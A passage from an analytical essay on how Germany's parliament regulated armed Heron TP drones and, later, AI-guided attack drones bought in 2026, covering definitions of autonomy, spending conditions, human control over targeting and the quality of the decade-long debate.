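- **Weapons with autonomous functions** can carry out individual functions without human action. They use artificial intelligence and other technologies that allow the system to learn or to optimise how it does its task. They are always subject to a framework of human control.
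- **Partly or fully automated weapons** carry out only certain tasks, following fixed if-then rules. They too are always subject to a framework of human control.

The government expressly rejected the first class and said it planned to buy none. It called automated weapons indispensable and noted that the Bundeswehr already had them. It said that in future the Bundeswehr should also have weapons with autonomous functions. Research was under way on unmanned systems for land, air and sea, and covered armament as well as transport and sensors.

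That was eight months after the committees had approved the missiles for the Heron TP. Until then, the government had mostly answered questions about autonomy by rejecting autonomous weapons. It could keep doing so because it used a different name for the weapons it now wanted.

The government did not explain the key phrase "framework of human control". It could mean that a soldier approves every target, or that a soldier chooses an area, sets a time limit and launches the weapon. The word "always" makes control part of the definition, so it does not help anyone judge whether people control a particular weapon well enough.

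There may also be very few weapons of the kind Germany rejects. An army has little use for a weapon that its own officers cannot direct, limit or stop. The British government told the UN talks that it saw no military use for a fully autonomous lethal weapon. A state therefore gives up very little by renouncing such weapons.

### Testing the definition on the Harpy

The Harpy is an Israeli attack drone from the 1990s. It flies over a defined area and searches for radar signals that match stored patterns. When it finds one, it dives at the source and explodes. No person approves the individual target. Grünwald and Kehl note that specialists often call it automated because it has little computing power and follows a fairly rigid programme, although its behaviour alone would make it a textbook autonomous weapon.

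The definitions in use around 2020 give different results:

| Definition | What makes a weapon autonomous | Is the Harpy autonomous? |
|---|---|---|
| German government, 2022 | It is wholly outside human control | No, it is automated because it follows fixed rules |
| US defence department, 2012 | Once activated, it selects and attacks targets without further human action | Yes |
| Russia, 2018 | It is an unmanned device, other than ammunition, that can carry out tasks by itself | Probably not, since it destroys itself like a missile |
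| China, 2018 | It has five features, including that nobody can stop it and that it can learn | No, since it cannot learn |
| Grünwald and Kehl, 2020 | It reacts purposefully to unforeseen events in complex surroundings, with little or no human control | No, but it is a forerunner |

Suppose a crew launches a Harpy against an air-defence radar, and the enemy drives the radar into the yard of a clinic while the drone is circling. The Harpy attacks anyway, because it can detect only the radar's signal. The officer who ordered the launch still had some control, because he knew that the drone would attack any matching radar in the area, and he could have chosen a shorter flight or an area without a clinic.

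Suppose engineers replace the radar receiver with a camera and software trained on thousands of pictures to recognize radar vehicles. Under the German scheme, the drone moves from the automated class to the class with autonomous functions. The soldier still chooses the area and launches the drone, but he has less control in practice because he cannot predict as well what it will attack. The scheme nevertheless places both drones within human control.

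The German classes help separate predictable software from software that learns. They do not settle whether a person has to approve the target, which was what the critics had been asking. Grünwald and Kehl observed that states' definitions regularly reflect their own interests. Germany's definition fits that observation, since it rules out only what the Bundeswehr does not want.

A tighter rule was possible, as the European Defence Fund, which pays for arms research and development, shows. By 2019 the EU's member states had agreed on a draft that barred the fund from paying for lethal autonomous weapons without the possibility of meaningful human control over selecting and attacking targets in strikes against people. Early warning and defensive countermeasures were exempt. The word "meaningful" is open to dispute, and the rule would not cover a Harpy that attacks radars. But it addresses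 the decision that matters, and it works like a German spending condition.

### Germany and a ban

Germany pursued its promised ban mainly in Geneva, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members began to discuss autonomous weapons in 2014 and must agree unanimously on any result. In November 2017 Germany and France jointly proposed measures that stopped well short of a ban. States would declare that people make the final decision on lethal force and keep sufficient control over lethal weapons, and that the law of war applies in full. They could choose to share their experience with weapons reviews and let observers attend demonstrations. A politically binding code of conduct would follow.

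The German government said it could not get a ban through at the time because states' positions were too far apart, which was a fair description. The United States and Britain saw no need for new rules, and Russia did not want existing systems covered. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 120 states, wanted a binding instrument and a moratorium until it was in place, and did not accept political declarations as a substitute. The European Parliament called for a ban in 2014 and for negotiations on a binding one in 2018. Also in 2018, the CDU, CSU and SPD repeated their promise of a ban in their new coalition agreement, so the government was promising more at home than it was proposing in Geneva.

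Grünwald and Kehl wrote that the joint proposal had attracted wide attention. They also warned that a slow search for consensus would let autonomous weapons develop and spread, which would make agreement harder.

In 2022 Germany joined France and other European countries in proposing that states outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate other weapons with autonomous features. This division matches the classes that the government presented to the Bundestag that December. Germany also voted for the UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 and for another a year later. The second resolution opened consultations in New York alongside the talks in Geneva. These votes committed Germany to more discussion. Under Germany's own definition, a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not affect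 any weapon that the Bundeswehr planned to buy.

### Did arming lead to autonomy?

Dickow and Schörnig correctly predicted that the German armed forces would come to want weapons with autonomous functions, but it is much less clear that arming the Heron TP contributed to this.

The order of events is evidence against the claim that armed drones lead to autonomous weapons. The Harpy, which finds its own targets, dates from the 1990s, while the United States first fired from a drone in combat in October 2001. Weapons of this kind were therefore in service before armed remotely piloted drones, and they developed alongside them, in missiles and air defence. The Bundeswehr's MANTIS system, which protects against aircraft and incoming projectiles at close range, can in principle identify and engage them without human action once soldiers have switched it on. By 2020, at least 30 states had acquired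 advanced combat drones and ten had used them to attack. Grünwald and Kehl found that autonomy in these aircraft was usually limited to flying, navigation and reconnaissance, and that people generally still fired the weapons by remote control. Almost two decades of armed drones had not led to autonomous weapons, at least not among the drones themselves.

If the Bundestag had refused the missiles in 2022, Germany would probably still have wanted attack drones. The government was also researching unmanned systems for land and sea, and that research did not depend on the five leased Heron TPs. The war in Ukraine gave it stronger reasons to want attack drones than the Heron TP did, because drones there have to work against jamming and air defences.

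Koch's comparison even suggests that arming drones could reduce the demand for autonomous weapons, because an army whose crews can watch a target for hours and call off a missile has less need of fire-and-forget weapons. But this holds only where a slow drone can survive and its radio link is secure, as in Mali or Afghanistan. Neither is likely against a well-equipped enemy, and there the pressures toward autonomy that Dickow, Schörnig and Dahlmann described apply in full.

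The slippery-slope argument is stronger as a claim about rules. Anyone can check whether a country is following a rule of "no weapons on unmanned aircraft". Once Germany gave up that rule, the main one left was its rejection of weapons wholly outside human control, which hardly any army would want to break. Dickow had foreseen this when he wrote that a definition could not keep autonomous functions out.

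His remedy was still too broad to win. Members who accepted the case for protecting soldiers would have had to vote against arming drones because of weapons that did not yet exist, and the ministry could truthfully reply that the Heron TP was not one of them. The SPD could have made a narrower demand that was harder to dismiss, asking the ministry to list which drone functions work without human action and to report every software update that adds one. The CDU and CSU needed SPD votes to arm the drones from 2018 to 2021, so they would have had to discuss such a demand.

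## Whether the conditions carried over to AI-guided attack drones

### The Heron TP without its missiles

In December 2022 the government expected the first armed Heron TP by mid-2024. In May 2024 the Bundeswehr flew the drone in German airspace for the first time, in a trial, and said it would carry no weapons there. In early July the German Heron TPs were still unarmed, according to Defense Magazine's *Killing with a joystick is bad* (2024).

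One of the 2022 conditions had not been met. The budget committee wanted binding principles for the use of armed drones, and under the reported draft the defence and foreign affairs committees had to approve them. Ingo Gädechens, a CDU defence specialist, asked the government several times about its progress, and each time it replied that the principles were "the subject of ministerial coordination". By then, 27 months had passed since the vote, and four years since the defence ministry had published 15 principles of its own.

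The condition had force, though not quite in the way its supporters intended. The ministries had not finished the text, so the committees could not approve it, and without it no crew could use the missiles. For a while, as Frei had predicted, the conditions kept the weapon from soldiers. Few soldiers missed it, however, because the Bundeswehr had left Afghanistan in 2021 and Mali at the end of 2023, the two countries for which the lease had set a price.

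It is unclear whether the missiles have become usable since then, or when. The Bundestag does not appear to have passed a mandate that allows them, so there is no example yet of what parliament's "explicit" approval would look like.

The 2022 conditions regulate what the Bundeswehr may do, so they do not cover an Israeli crew flying an aircraft that Germany pays for. This gap emerged in October 2023, after Hamas's attack, when Germany reportedly let Israel use up to two of the leased Heron TPs, which were still in Israel to train German crews. Marischka had raised a similar problem in 2014, when he wrote about German help with other countries' target lists.

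### Approval within two weeks

*Germany to order strike drones worth $638 million* (Arab News, 2026), a Reuters story from 11 February 2026, reported that the government planned to buy attack drones for 536 million euros from two German start-ups, Helsing and Stark Defence. The budget committee approved the contracts on 25 February. The drones were the German military's first attack drones, according to AFP's *German MPs approve military drones deal with start-ups Stark, Helsing* (2026).

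The first order of attack drones cost three and a half times as much as the Heron TP's missiles. It draws on framework agreements worth up to 4.4 billion euros for a five-digit number of drones through 2029, according to Großwald's *Signal No. 2 · Bundestag loitering-munition* (2026). The purchase was proposed by Defence Minister Boris Pistorius, whose party, the SPD, had delayed missiles for five Heron TPs in 2020.

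Preparations had taken longer than two weeks. German newspapers reported in spring 2025 that the ministry was ordering drones from the same two firms for trials, so the whole decision took somewhat under a year. The decision on the Heron TP took almost ten years, from de Maizière's first interview to the vote on its missiles.

The committee attached conditions to the contracts, capping them at one billion euros each and requiring a new vote for anything above that, according to Table.Media's *Bundestag's Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026). DroneXL (2026) put the cap at two billion for both firms together and added that the ministry has to report to parliament on all future spending under the seven-year agreements. Großwald called the arrangement control by instalment. In this respect the committee did better than in 2022, when it approved all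 140 missiles at once. It also follows up on its conditions. The Bundestag agenda for the same sitting included a progress report on a May 2022 spending condition about former chancellor Gerhard Schröder's office.

But the reported conditions are about money. None of the published accounts mentions a rule on who approves a target, how long a drone may search or which software changes parliament should be told about. The criticism that reached the press was raised by the Greens in the committee and concerned the American investor Peter Thiel, who owns a stake in Stark.

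The ministry also wanted an innovation clause in the contracts to keep the drones' technology up to date for years, according to Table.Media's *How the Bundeswehr wants to keep its combat drones up to date* (2026). This is sensible for a weapon whose opponents keep changing their jamming. But it also means that the committee approved the drones without being able to see the software they would later run. An update could add a new ability to pick targets under a contract the committee has already approved.

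There seems to have been no public hearing on the purchase, and no equivalent of the legal and ethical assessment that the coalition had promised in 2018. IMI, the anti-militarist association that Marischka had represented at the 2014 hearing, complained that people were arguing over whether the drones worked and hardly anyone was discussing the politics of the purchase any more.

The AfD asked the federal government (Bundesregierung) what it had learned from the years of discussion about arming drones. Without naming a lesson, the government replied in *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026) that the armed forces need AI-supported weapons to defend the country. For the rest, it referred to an earlier answer that the Bundeswehr obeys the applicable laws and rules.

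### Rheinmetall and the trials in Lithuania

Soon after the February vote, the ministry planned to buy attack drones from a third supplier, Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms company, for up to 2.4 billion euros, according to Table.Media's *The federal government plans to purchase Rheinmetall combat drones* (2026). Tassev, writing in the left-wing newspaper junge Welt, reported that the ministry submitted the proposal one week and wanted the committee to approve it the next. Monroy (2026) reported in *German drones in Lithuania could collide with international law* that by November the Bundeswehr was buying large numbers of drones from all three firms.

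The committee handles such proposals in batches. On 4 November 2026 it approved six defence projects worth almost 1.5 billion euros in one sitting, according to hartpunkt's *1,5 Milliarden Euro* (2026).

Preparing the drones for service has taken longer than the paperwork. On 29 October, eight months after the vote, Pistorius said their technical qualification was nearly complete, according to dpa-AFX's *Pistorius* (2026). In late November the German armoured brigade in Lithuania, which is to get the drones first, flew about 100 of them at a training area 20 kilometres from the border with Belarus. The drones, Helsing's HX-2 and Stark's Virtus, carried plaster instead of explosive.

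### How an attack drone finds its target

An attack with such a drone runs roughly like this:

1. **Search:** A reconnaissance drone films the area and sends pictures and positions to the ground. In Lithuania these aircraft came from another German firm, Quantum Systems.
2. **Recognition:** Software compares the pictures with patterns it learned in training and marks objects that resemble, for instance, a tank.
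3. **Assignment:** The software proposes which attack drone should take which target.
4. **Approval:** A soldier confirms the proposal or rejects it.
5. **Approach:** The attack drone flies to the area, circles if it has to, and picks out the target with its own sensors.
6. **Dive:** It steers into the target and explodes. As long as the radio link holds, the soldier can still call it off.

The soldier decides at the fourth step, after software has done much of the selecting. According to Wiegold (2026), in *Bundestags-Studie zu autonomen Waffen*, a human so far supervises both target recognition and assignment, but the software does much of this itself and the operator only confirms. Dickow warned the defence committee about this arrangement in 2014.

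How much the soldier's confirmation matters depends on what else is in the area. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software marks nine out of ten tanks and wrongly marks 2 per cent of all other vehicles. On a road with ten tanks and 200 civilian cars, trucks and tractors, it marks nine tanks and about four other vehicles. Almost a third of its proposals are wrong, and the soldier has to catch them. On a stretch with ten tanks and ten other vehicles, the same software wrongly marks a vehicle only about once in five searches.

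The Bundestag's research service thinks that less human involvement may be enough at sea or in air combat than in a city (*Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme*, 2026). It found no rule of international law that specifies which decisions a person must take part in. The test is whether the attack as a whole respects the law.

### When the radio link fails

The dispute over the German drones is mainly about what they do after an enemy jams the link to their operators. The HX-2 can reportedly recognise and attack targets without a connection. Stark also designed the Virtus to operate autonomously, and Rheinmetall's FV-014 continues with automated routines.

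The research service collected requirements that specialists have proposed for a weapon flying without a link:

- It attacks only a specific target that someone identified beforehand, and does not hunt for anything that fits a general profile.
- Soldiers keep the area and the time in which it acts alone extremely small.
- It shuts down or returns when the time runs out or it leaves the area.
- It behaves predictably when a sensor fails or conditions change.

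Frank Sauer of the Bundeswehr University in Munich, who once worked as an expert in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, concludes that the German drones raise no control problem if soldiers use them correctly. Wiegold, who quotes him, discloses that they make a podcast together. Monroy took the same paper as a reason to doubt that the drones comply with international law. He cites its finding that software cannot currently identify and select targets lawfully without a human, because algorithms lack the understanding of context needed to decide when a person or an object becomes a legitimate target.

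Both readings can be right, because they apply to different uses of the same drone. If a soldier has approved a particular tank as a target and the link breaks during the dive, the drone behaves much like the fire-and-forget missiles that armies have used for decades. Monroy is thinking of a drone that circles for hours and dives on whatever matches a stored shape or heat image, much like the Harpy but with a camera instead of a radar receiver. Sauer's argument therefore depends mostly on the word "correctly", which the spending conditions reported in February do not define.

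### The conditions of 2022, one by one

The 2022 resolution dealt with the Heron TP. The principles it demanded apply to "armed unmanned aircraft systems", a phrase wide enough to include attack drones, but armies class attack drones as ammunition ("loitering munition"). In November 2026 the government told parliament that the legal requirements for armed unmanned systems do not differ from those for other weapons, according to the Bundestag's *Vorgaben beim Einsatz bewaffneter unbemannter Systeme* (2026). This is hard to fault as a statement of law, but it returns to de Maizière's 2012 position that drones need no special rules, which the 2022 conditions had moved away from.

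| Condition of 2022 | Attack drones on a mission abroad | Attack drones defending Lithuania |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on extrajudicial killing | Applies, since it repeats the law | Applies |
| Explicit mandate | Could apply, if the request names attack drones | Could apply on paper, but the vote may come after the drones have flown |
| Crew in the area of operations | Could apply, but does little once the link fails | Makes no sense as a safeguard, because the crew is there anyway |
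| Human decision to fire | Could apply to every target while the link holds | Could apply, but the ministry wants exceptions |
| Published rules | Could apply; the ministry has published general ones for AI | The same |
| Reporting to parliament | Could apply; the reported duties concern spending | The same |
| Damage assessment | Could apply if a second drone watches | Could apply, but seldom practical in a large war |

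The Heron TP's release procedure carries over least well to AI-guided attack drones. It calls for an officer, usually a major or above, and a legal adviser, except in self-defence. If the two needed five minutes for each target, the 100 drones in Lithuania would have taken them more than eight hours, and the Bundeswehr plans to own tens of thousands. No army approves artillery targets that way. A workable version would have officers approve targets in groups or delegate approval to lower ranks, but the 2020 principles provide for neither except in self-defence.

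The ministry has gone further than delegation. Till Eckert of the investigative newsroom Correctiv asked it where in an attack a human must decide. *Autonome Waffen* (Eckert, 2026) reports that a spokeswoman would not give a general answer. She insisted that the decision to use force stays with people, but gave two cases in which a weapon could act without further human interaction. One is a ship's defence system that fights off incoming missiles, drones or attack boats after a human has released it. The other is suppressive fire on enemy positions to rescue isolated soldiers. Koch had already made an exception for ships in 2014.

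The rescue case is harder to accept, because civilians may be near enemy positions on land. It also makes the protection of soldiers a reason to let a weapon fire without asking a human again. From 2012 to 2022, that protection was the reason for arming drones operated by human crews, and the reported 2022 resolution made it a guiding principle.

The government's wording has loosened accordingly. In 2020 it told the Left Party that a human must decide on, control and take responsibility for the use of a weapon. The ministry's new AI concept adds that human control is not the same as human interaction. The Bundeswehr (2026) says on its website that people should continue to make "the important decisions", but does not specify who makes the others.

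The defence ministry's AI concept, whose public version appeared in August 2026, is nevertheless the closest thing Germany has to principles for such weapons. It sets out what Germany and France regard as adequate control. Soldiers must be trained, understand how the weapon works, and precisely define each mission's aim, types of target, duration and area. Someone in a responsible chain of command must answer for the decision and for any breach of the law.

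Limits on time and area suit an attack drone better than anything in the 2022 conditions, which were written for a crew watching a screen. In the invented road example, an officer could confine the drone to the stretch with few civilians. But the concept gives no figures for these limits, and it refers to types of target rather than individual targets. An order to attack "tanks, in this valley, for one hour" would satisfy it, although nobody would have approved any particular tank as a target.

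The ministry also wants staff who did not develop the software to check it, and it wants a new check after every retraining. It expects relatively frequent changes to weapons and wants to be able to update their software even during a mission. The legal review of new weapons is a separate process. This part of the concept does not make clear whether that review must be repeated when an update changes how a drone recognises targets. The ministry wrote these requirements for itself, as it did the 15 principles, and can rewrite them.

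A strike by an attack drone is harder to check afterwards than one by the Heron TP, because the Heron TP stays overhead and films the damage, while an attack drone destroys itself in the explosion. The ministry requires AI systems to log their data and decisions in storage that nobody can alter, but a drone whose link is jammed cannot transmit its log. Records are therefore likely to be least complete for attacks in which the software acted alone.

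### A mandate for Lithuania

The AfD also asked how the Bundestag would decide on the rules of engagement for AI-supported weapons abroad. The government answered on 31 March 2026 that the Bundeswehr needs a specific mandate for every armed deployment and that parliament sets the framework in that mandate. This fairly describes a mission like the one in Mali, where members would know before the vote which weapons the troops were taking.

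The brigade in Lithuania is there to deter an attack. The Parliamentary Participation Act requires a mandate once soldiers take part in armed operations or can expect to, so the brigade does not need one while it only trains and stands ready. The full Bundestag therefore never receives a list of the brigade's capabilities, whether or not they include attack drones.

If Russian troops crossed the border one night, the government would order the brigade to fight under the Act's emergency rule and would have to ask the Bundestag for approval promptly. By the time members voted, soldiers might have launched hundreds of drones. Members could only approve or reject the deployment as a whole. Rejecting it would mean withdrawing German troops from an ally under attack, and hardly any members would do that because they objected to one weapon. The mandate would still settle whether Germany fights,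 which is its main purpose, but it would give parliament almost no say over how the drones choose their targets.

The rule on where the crew sits also fails to serve its purpose, but for a different reason. The SPD wanted crews close enough to judge the danger realistically. The brigade's drone operators would be in Lithuania with everyone else, so the ministry would meet the condition automatically. But the danger depends on how far away the drone is when it loses contact and how long it then keeps searching, and a soldier nearby can do as little about that as one in Germany.

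The principle of protecting soldiers also gives little guidance in a war to defend Lithuania, because almost any attack on the invading army protects some German soldier. On a patrol in Mali, it would have distinguished a strike on an ambush from a strike on a distant weapons store.

The budget committee is therefore the only body in parliament with a regular say before a war begins. It votes again when a contract reaches its cap, and it can attach any conditions it chooses.

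### The case for speed and the case against it

Pistorius gave the government's general argument in an April 2023 order to the armed forces, which IMI (2026) quotes critically. He made time everyone's top priority and said the Bundeswehr would now drop self-imposed rules that were stricter than the law. He was writing about procurement, but most of the 2022 conditions also fit his description, because they go beyond what the law requires.

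The argument for the attack drones is stronger than it was for the Heron TP. Russia is using large numbers of drones in Ukraine, and jamming makes weapons that depend on a radio link unreliable. The government considers credible deterrence essential and counts AI-supported attack drones as part of it. It has also promised Ukraine a further 50,000 attack drones. It would be difficult to explain to the soldiers in Lithuania why they must wait through another ten-year debate for a weapon that Germany is already funding for Ukraine.

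Nicole Gohlke, the Left Party member who had commissioned the research service's paper, said that anyone buying drones that can attack without a radio link "knowingly accepts breaches of international law". Her charge goes beyond the paper, which does not classify autonomous functions as unlawful in themselves. She also demanded an examination of the Helsing, Stark and Rheinmetall systems, which is more modest and harder to refuse. Her party tabled a motion for a binding international ban and regulation, which was on the Bundestag's agenda for 12 November, according to its *Linke fordert Verbot und Regulierung autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026).

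Marxsen left automatic weapons out of his 2020 statement but addresses them in *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg* (2026). He considers the basic questions about AI in weapons unresolved, wants a more precise idea of what human control means, and urges Germany to press for international rules. Days later, the states in the UN weapons convention ended their conference in Geneva without a mandate to negotiate such rules. In September, their experts had agreed to describe lethal autonomous weapons as systems that can identify, select and engage a target without needing a human. Whether the HX-2 fits this description depends on what the drone does after losing its link.

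The government has the better argument about needing the drones quickly, but it has not explained why the rules for them had to wait. The committee voted two weeks after the first reports of the order, and eight months later the drones were still in technical qualification. A defence committee hearing in March on who approves a target and how long a drone may keep flying on its own would not have delayed any deliveries.

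## How the German process measures up as deliberation

Germany took almost ten years to approve 140 missiles, but the length of time is weak evidence of the decision's quality, because a parliament can wait without discussing anything. Theorists of deliberative democracy hold that a decision gains legitimacy from the discussion before the vote as well as from the vote itself. The American theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson expect decision-makers to give reasons that others can understand and could accept, and to reach results that bind everyone for now but stay open to challenge. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas argues that a rule is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a fair discussion.

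Political scientists have turned these ideas into a scoring system, the Discourse Quality Index. Coders read parliamentary speeches and record whether speakers give reasons for their demands, how they treat the other side's arguments and whether they offer a compromise. Polle (2026) instead used qualitative methods in *To Procure or Not to Procure*, a large academic study of the drone debate. She analysed well over 500 Bundestag documents, mainly from 2009 to 2019, and found the debate highly complex, emotional and politicised.

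The theory and the index together suggest four tests: whether participants gave reasons in public, whether they heard those affected, whether their positions were open to argument, and whether the results are binding.

### Reasons given in public

A speaker who says only that Germany needs armed drones scores zero for justification on the index. She scores higher if she explains that a drone crew watching an ambush could fire at once, so the soldiers under attack would get help sooner. Germany does well on justification because the defence ministry published its case in 2020 and the parties gave written reasons with their motions, and anyone can still read both.

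But many of the reasons members gave concerned American drones. Berlin Policy Journal's *Red Herring & Black Swan* counted 102 occasions between 2006 and 2014 on which drones came up in the Bundestag, in debates or in written questions. Almost half were about American drones, which leaves about six a year on everything else. On 31 January 2013, members were supposed to question the government about its plans to buy drones, but they kept returning to Pakistan. A liberal member finally asked, "What does this have to do with our procurement plans, for God's sake?"

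The American strikes were relevant to the debate because they showed what a government could do with armed drones. But the Bundeswehr's small LUNA drone flew more than 6,000 sorties in Afghanistan between 2003 and 2014, and few people outside the armed forces noticed. Members of the Bundestag had a decade of German experience to discuss and made little use of it.

Public reasons also have to reach the public. The lawyer Ley (2022) wrote in *Das Ende der Zurückhaltung* that the government's attempts to take the drone debate to the public had mostly reached specialists who were already interested. She also blamed the Bundestag, which she thought had done too little to explain security policy to voters.

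### Those affected heard

Soldiers had a strong voice at the 2014 hearing and in the ministry's consultation, but people living where the drones would have flown did not. No Afghan or Malian organisation is among the recorded speakers at any of the public events.

A few Germans spoke about them. Dickow cited research among residents of the Afghan-Pakistani borderlands. A speaker at the peace groups' online hearing came from the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR), which supported two Yemeni men in a lawsuit against Germany. Ahmed and Khalid bin Ali Jaber said they had lost relatives in 2012, when an American drone struck the village of Khashamir during a wedding meal. According to DW, they argued that Germany was partly responsible because the drone's signals passed through the American base at Ramstein. ECCHR's *No responsibility, no consequences* dates the lawsuit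 to 2014. A higher court partly agreed with them in 2019, but their case ultimately failed in July 2025.

The case was about American drones, and the men did not get what they wanted. But for more than ten years German judges had to consider the men's account and answer it in writing, whereas no Bundestag committee had to do this for an Afghan or a Malian.

The consent of a host government is a poor substitute for hearing the residents of the country where the Bundeswehr operates, even though that government legally speaks for them. In October 2020 the German government told the Left Party that it would consider using armed drones on foreign territory only with the consent of the state concerned, in self-defence or under a binding UN Security Council resolution, and always with a Bundestag mandate. Seven weeks earlier, soldiers had overthrown the elected president of Mali, where the Bundeswehr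 was operating. A government that invites foreign troops to fight its enemies is also badly placed to speak for the villages where those enemies live.

Hearing such people would have been practical, since more than 200,000 Afghan citizens lived in Germany in 2020 and the ministry was already linking rooms by video. Their evidence might have helped either side, because families threatened by the Taliban may want a drone overhead, while those living next to a rocket launcher may fear one.

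They could also have told members what a camera cannot show. In January 2021 French jets bombed a gathering near the Malian village of Bounti after a drone had filmed it. UN investigators interviewed villagers and concluded that the gathering was a wedding and that 19 of the 22 dead were civilians. France rejected the findings.

The ministry itself wrote the principle on psychological effects on civilians, and no civilian from a deployment area had a known part in it.

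### Positions open to argument

The index also scores respect for counterarguments and willingness to compromise. Researchers who used it found that politicians justify their demands better in public but treat opponents with more respect behind closed doors. That greater respect may have helped the SPD's confidential project group agree to armed drones under certain conditions.

The ministry also made small concessions, which it could easily accept. Dahlmann noted that its 2020 principles took up demands from the SPD, but that most of them already applied to the Bundeswehr's unarmed drones and other aircraft.

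*Vom Ende her denken*, a post on the security policy blog Sicherheitspolitik-Blog from de Maizière's time as minister, called the debate a mock fight, arguing that the decision had essentially been taken and that buying armed drones was only a matter of time. It also complained that his remark about ethically neutral weapons had narrowed the discussion to the drones of the day and left out questions about later ones.

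The post underestimated how long the SPD could hold up the purchase. But it was right about the ministry, which never seriously proposed between 2012 and 2022 that Germany give up the option of armed drones.

Polle's explanation for the change in parliament makes persuasion look even less important. She found that armed drones slowly became a political option as people got used to the technology, new members arrived, parties revised their positions and events outside parliament intervened. She also lists a lack of new arguments among the causes. New members can change a chamber's majority without anyone changing their mind, as happened when the 2017 election brought in the FDP and the AfD, which both favoured arming drones.

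The Greens are the best counterexample, because they moved from rejection to qualified acceptance with some of the same politicians. But their congress changed the party's position by a margin of only four votes, as coalition talks approached.

### Results that bind

The debate achieved something, because the conditions it produced constrained the government. The ministry kept weapons off the Heron TP for almost four years because of the 2018 resolution, and the lack of principles for use delayed the missiles again after 2022.

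The rules, however, covered only particular drones. The reported conditions on the attack drones that the budget committee approved in 2026 concerned only money. A majority on one committee can also drop the 2022 conditions without a public debate. Under Gutmann and Thompson's standard, a later majority should be able to change the result but should have to give its reasons.

Ley saw a structural cause for such narrow results. The Bundestag's foreign affairs, defence and economic affairs committees hold no joint sittings and do no joint analysis, and the Constitutional Court's 1994 ruling led parliament to approve missions one at a time. She thought this probably contributed to the lack of a wider public debate. Three weeks after she wrote, the budget committee's draft resolution at least gave both the foreign affairs and defence committees a say over the principles for armed drones.

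### How much of the decade held any formal debate

Niklas Schörnig wrote in the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *High-Tech-Kriege* (2013) that before 2013 a "wall of silence" had surrounded both the American strikes and the Bundeswehr's plans to buy armed drones. He welcomed the debate that was finally starting, but it soon stopped again.

From de Maizière's interview in August 2012 to the vote in April 2022 there are 117 calendar months. A generous estimate counts every month in which parliament or the ministry was formally dealing with the arming of German drones:

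| Period | What happened | Months |
|---|---|---|
| October 2012 to May 2013 | The SPD's 39 questions, question time, a plenary debate, the government's reply | 8 |
| June and July 2014 | The defence committee's hearing, von der Leyen's speech | 2 |
| June 2018 | The budget committee approves the lease | 1 |
| May to December 2020 | The ministry's consultation and report, the second hearing, several motions | 8 |
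| April 2022 | The two committees approve the missiles | 1 |

The total is 20 months, or 17 per cent of the period. Adding the eight months of the SPD's project group, which was a party body, raises the share to 24 per cent. The table leaves out some written questions and votes on single motions, but it counts months when members were only waiting for a letter from a ministry.

Counting days gives a much smaller share. About a dozen public sessions clearly dealt with arming German drones. Even if the real number were twice as high, that would be 24 days out of roughly 3,500, or less than 1 per cent.

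For most of the remaining time, the ministry was comparing aircraft, a competitor was suing, or the parties were campaigning and negotiating coalitions. The defence committee went more than six years between its two hearings. According to GPIL's *A drone is a drone is a drone*, an article from the University of Bonn's project on German practice in international law, the committee scheduled the second hearing on 16 September 2020 and held it only 19 days later.

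Without the pauses, all this formal work would have taken parliament less than two years. Most of the delay was not deliberation, though some politicians surely thought about the subject in between, and a pause can help a party change its position without embarrassment.

### What the public thought

Polls from 2013 to 2015 contradict each other. Steinbrecher, Graf and colleagues (2021) collected them in *Sicherheits- und verteidigungspolitisches Meinungsbild in der Bundesrepublik Deutschland*, alongside two surveys by their own institute, the Bundeswehr's centre for military history and social sciences (ZMSBw).

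| Poll | For armed drones | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Stern magazine, April 2013 | 36% | 61% |
| Forsa, 2013 | 12% without conditions, 59% under certain conditions | About 25%, for a general ban |
| ARD television, summer 2014 | 30% | 64% |
| ZMSBw, 2014 | 31% | 41% |
| YouGov, April 2015 | 48% | 36% |
| ZMSBw, 2020 | 41% | 26% |

Much of the difference between the polls probably comes from their questions. Forsa let people accept armed drones under conditions, and most did. The ZMSBw offered a middle answer, which 26 per cent chose in 2020. Wording cannot explain all of it, since ARD and YouGov both asked about "combat drones" and got opposite majorities less than a year apart.

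The two ZMSBw surveys are the best guide to the trend because they asked the same question. The institute belongs to the Bundeswehr, but a polling company did the interviews, speaking in person to 2,277 randomly selected people in the summer of 2020. Support had risen by 10 points since 2014, and opposition had fallen by 15.

The Left Party's claim in the Bundestag in September 2020 that a clear majority rejected armed drones was therefore out of date, though the party could not have known this because the survey results were not published until March 2021. SPD voters were also more favourable to armed drones than their party was. A few months before the SPD refused its consent, 40 per cent of its voters supported armed drones and 25 per cent opposed them.

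Opinion thus shifted most clearly in the years when there was hardly any formal debate. The ministry's consultation had ended shortly before the interviews and may have contributed, but if Ley is right, it reached few ordinary voters. A later analysis, cited by Masuhr and Schaal (2026) in *Die Einschläge kommen näher*, found that a good opinion of the Bundeswehr was the strongest predictor of support for armed drones. This suggests that people's views of the army influenced them more than the arguments did.

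Masuhr and Schaal's study used an online survey by the polling company Civey from the second half of 2025. Of the respondents, 87 per cent wanted people to keep control over military AI. Asked whether protecting soldiers' lives should come before doubts about autonomous systems, 76 per cent agreed and only 4 per cent disagreed. Yet 41 per cent rejected autonomous weapons and 27 per cent supported them. When the question mentioned decisions to kill, opposition rose and support fell by about ten points each.

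Most respondents therefore want autonomous systems to protect soldiers and people to control those systems, and the survey did not make them choose between the two. It also did not ask them to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' lives, which Masuhr and Schaal list as a subject for further research. Much of the parliamentary debate had left out the same trade-off.

### France and Britain

*The Latecomer*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes Germany as late to armed drones compared with Britain and France, although the Bundeswehr had flown unarmed ones since the 1970s.

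France began flying unarmed American Reaper drones over the Sahel in early 2014. A Senate committee recommended arming them in May 2017, and the defence minister, Florence Parly, announced the decision that September. She said that armed drones were not killer robots and that the rules on the use of force would not change. Under the French constitution, the government must inform parliament within three days of sending troops abroad, and needs a vote only if the operation lasts more than four months.

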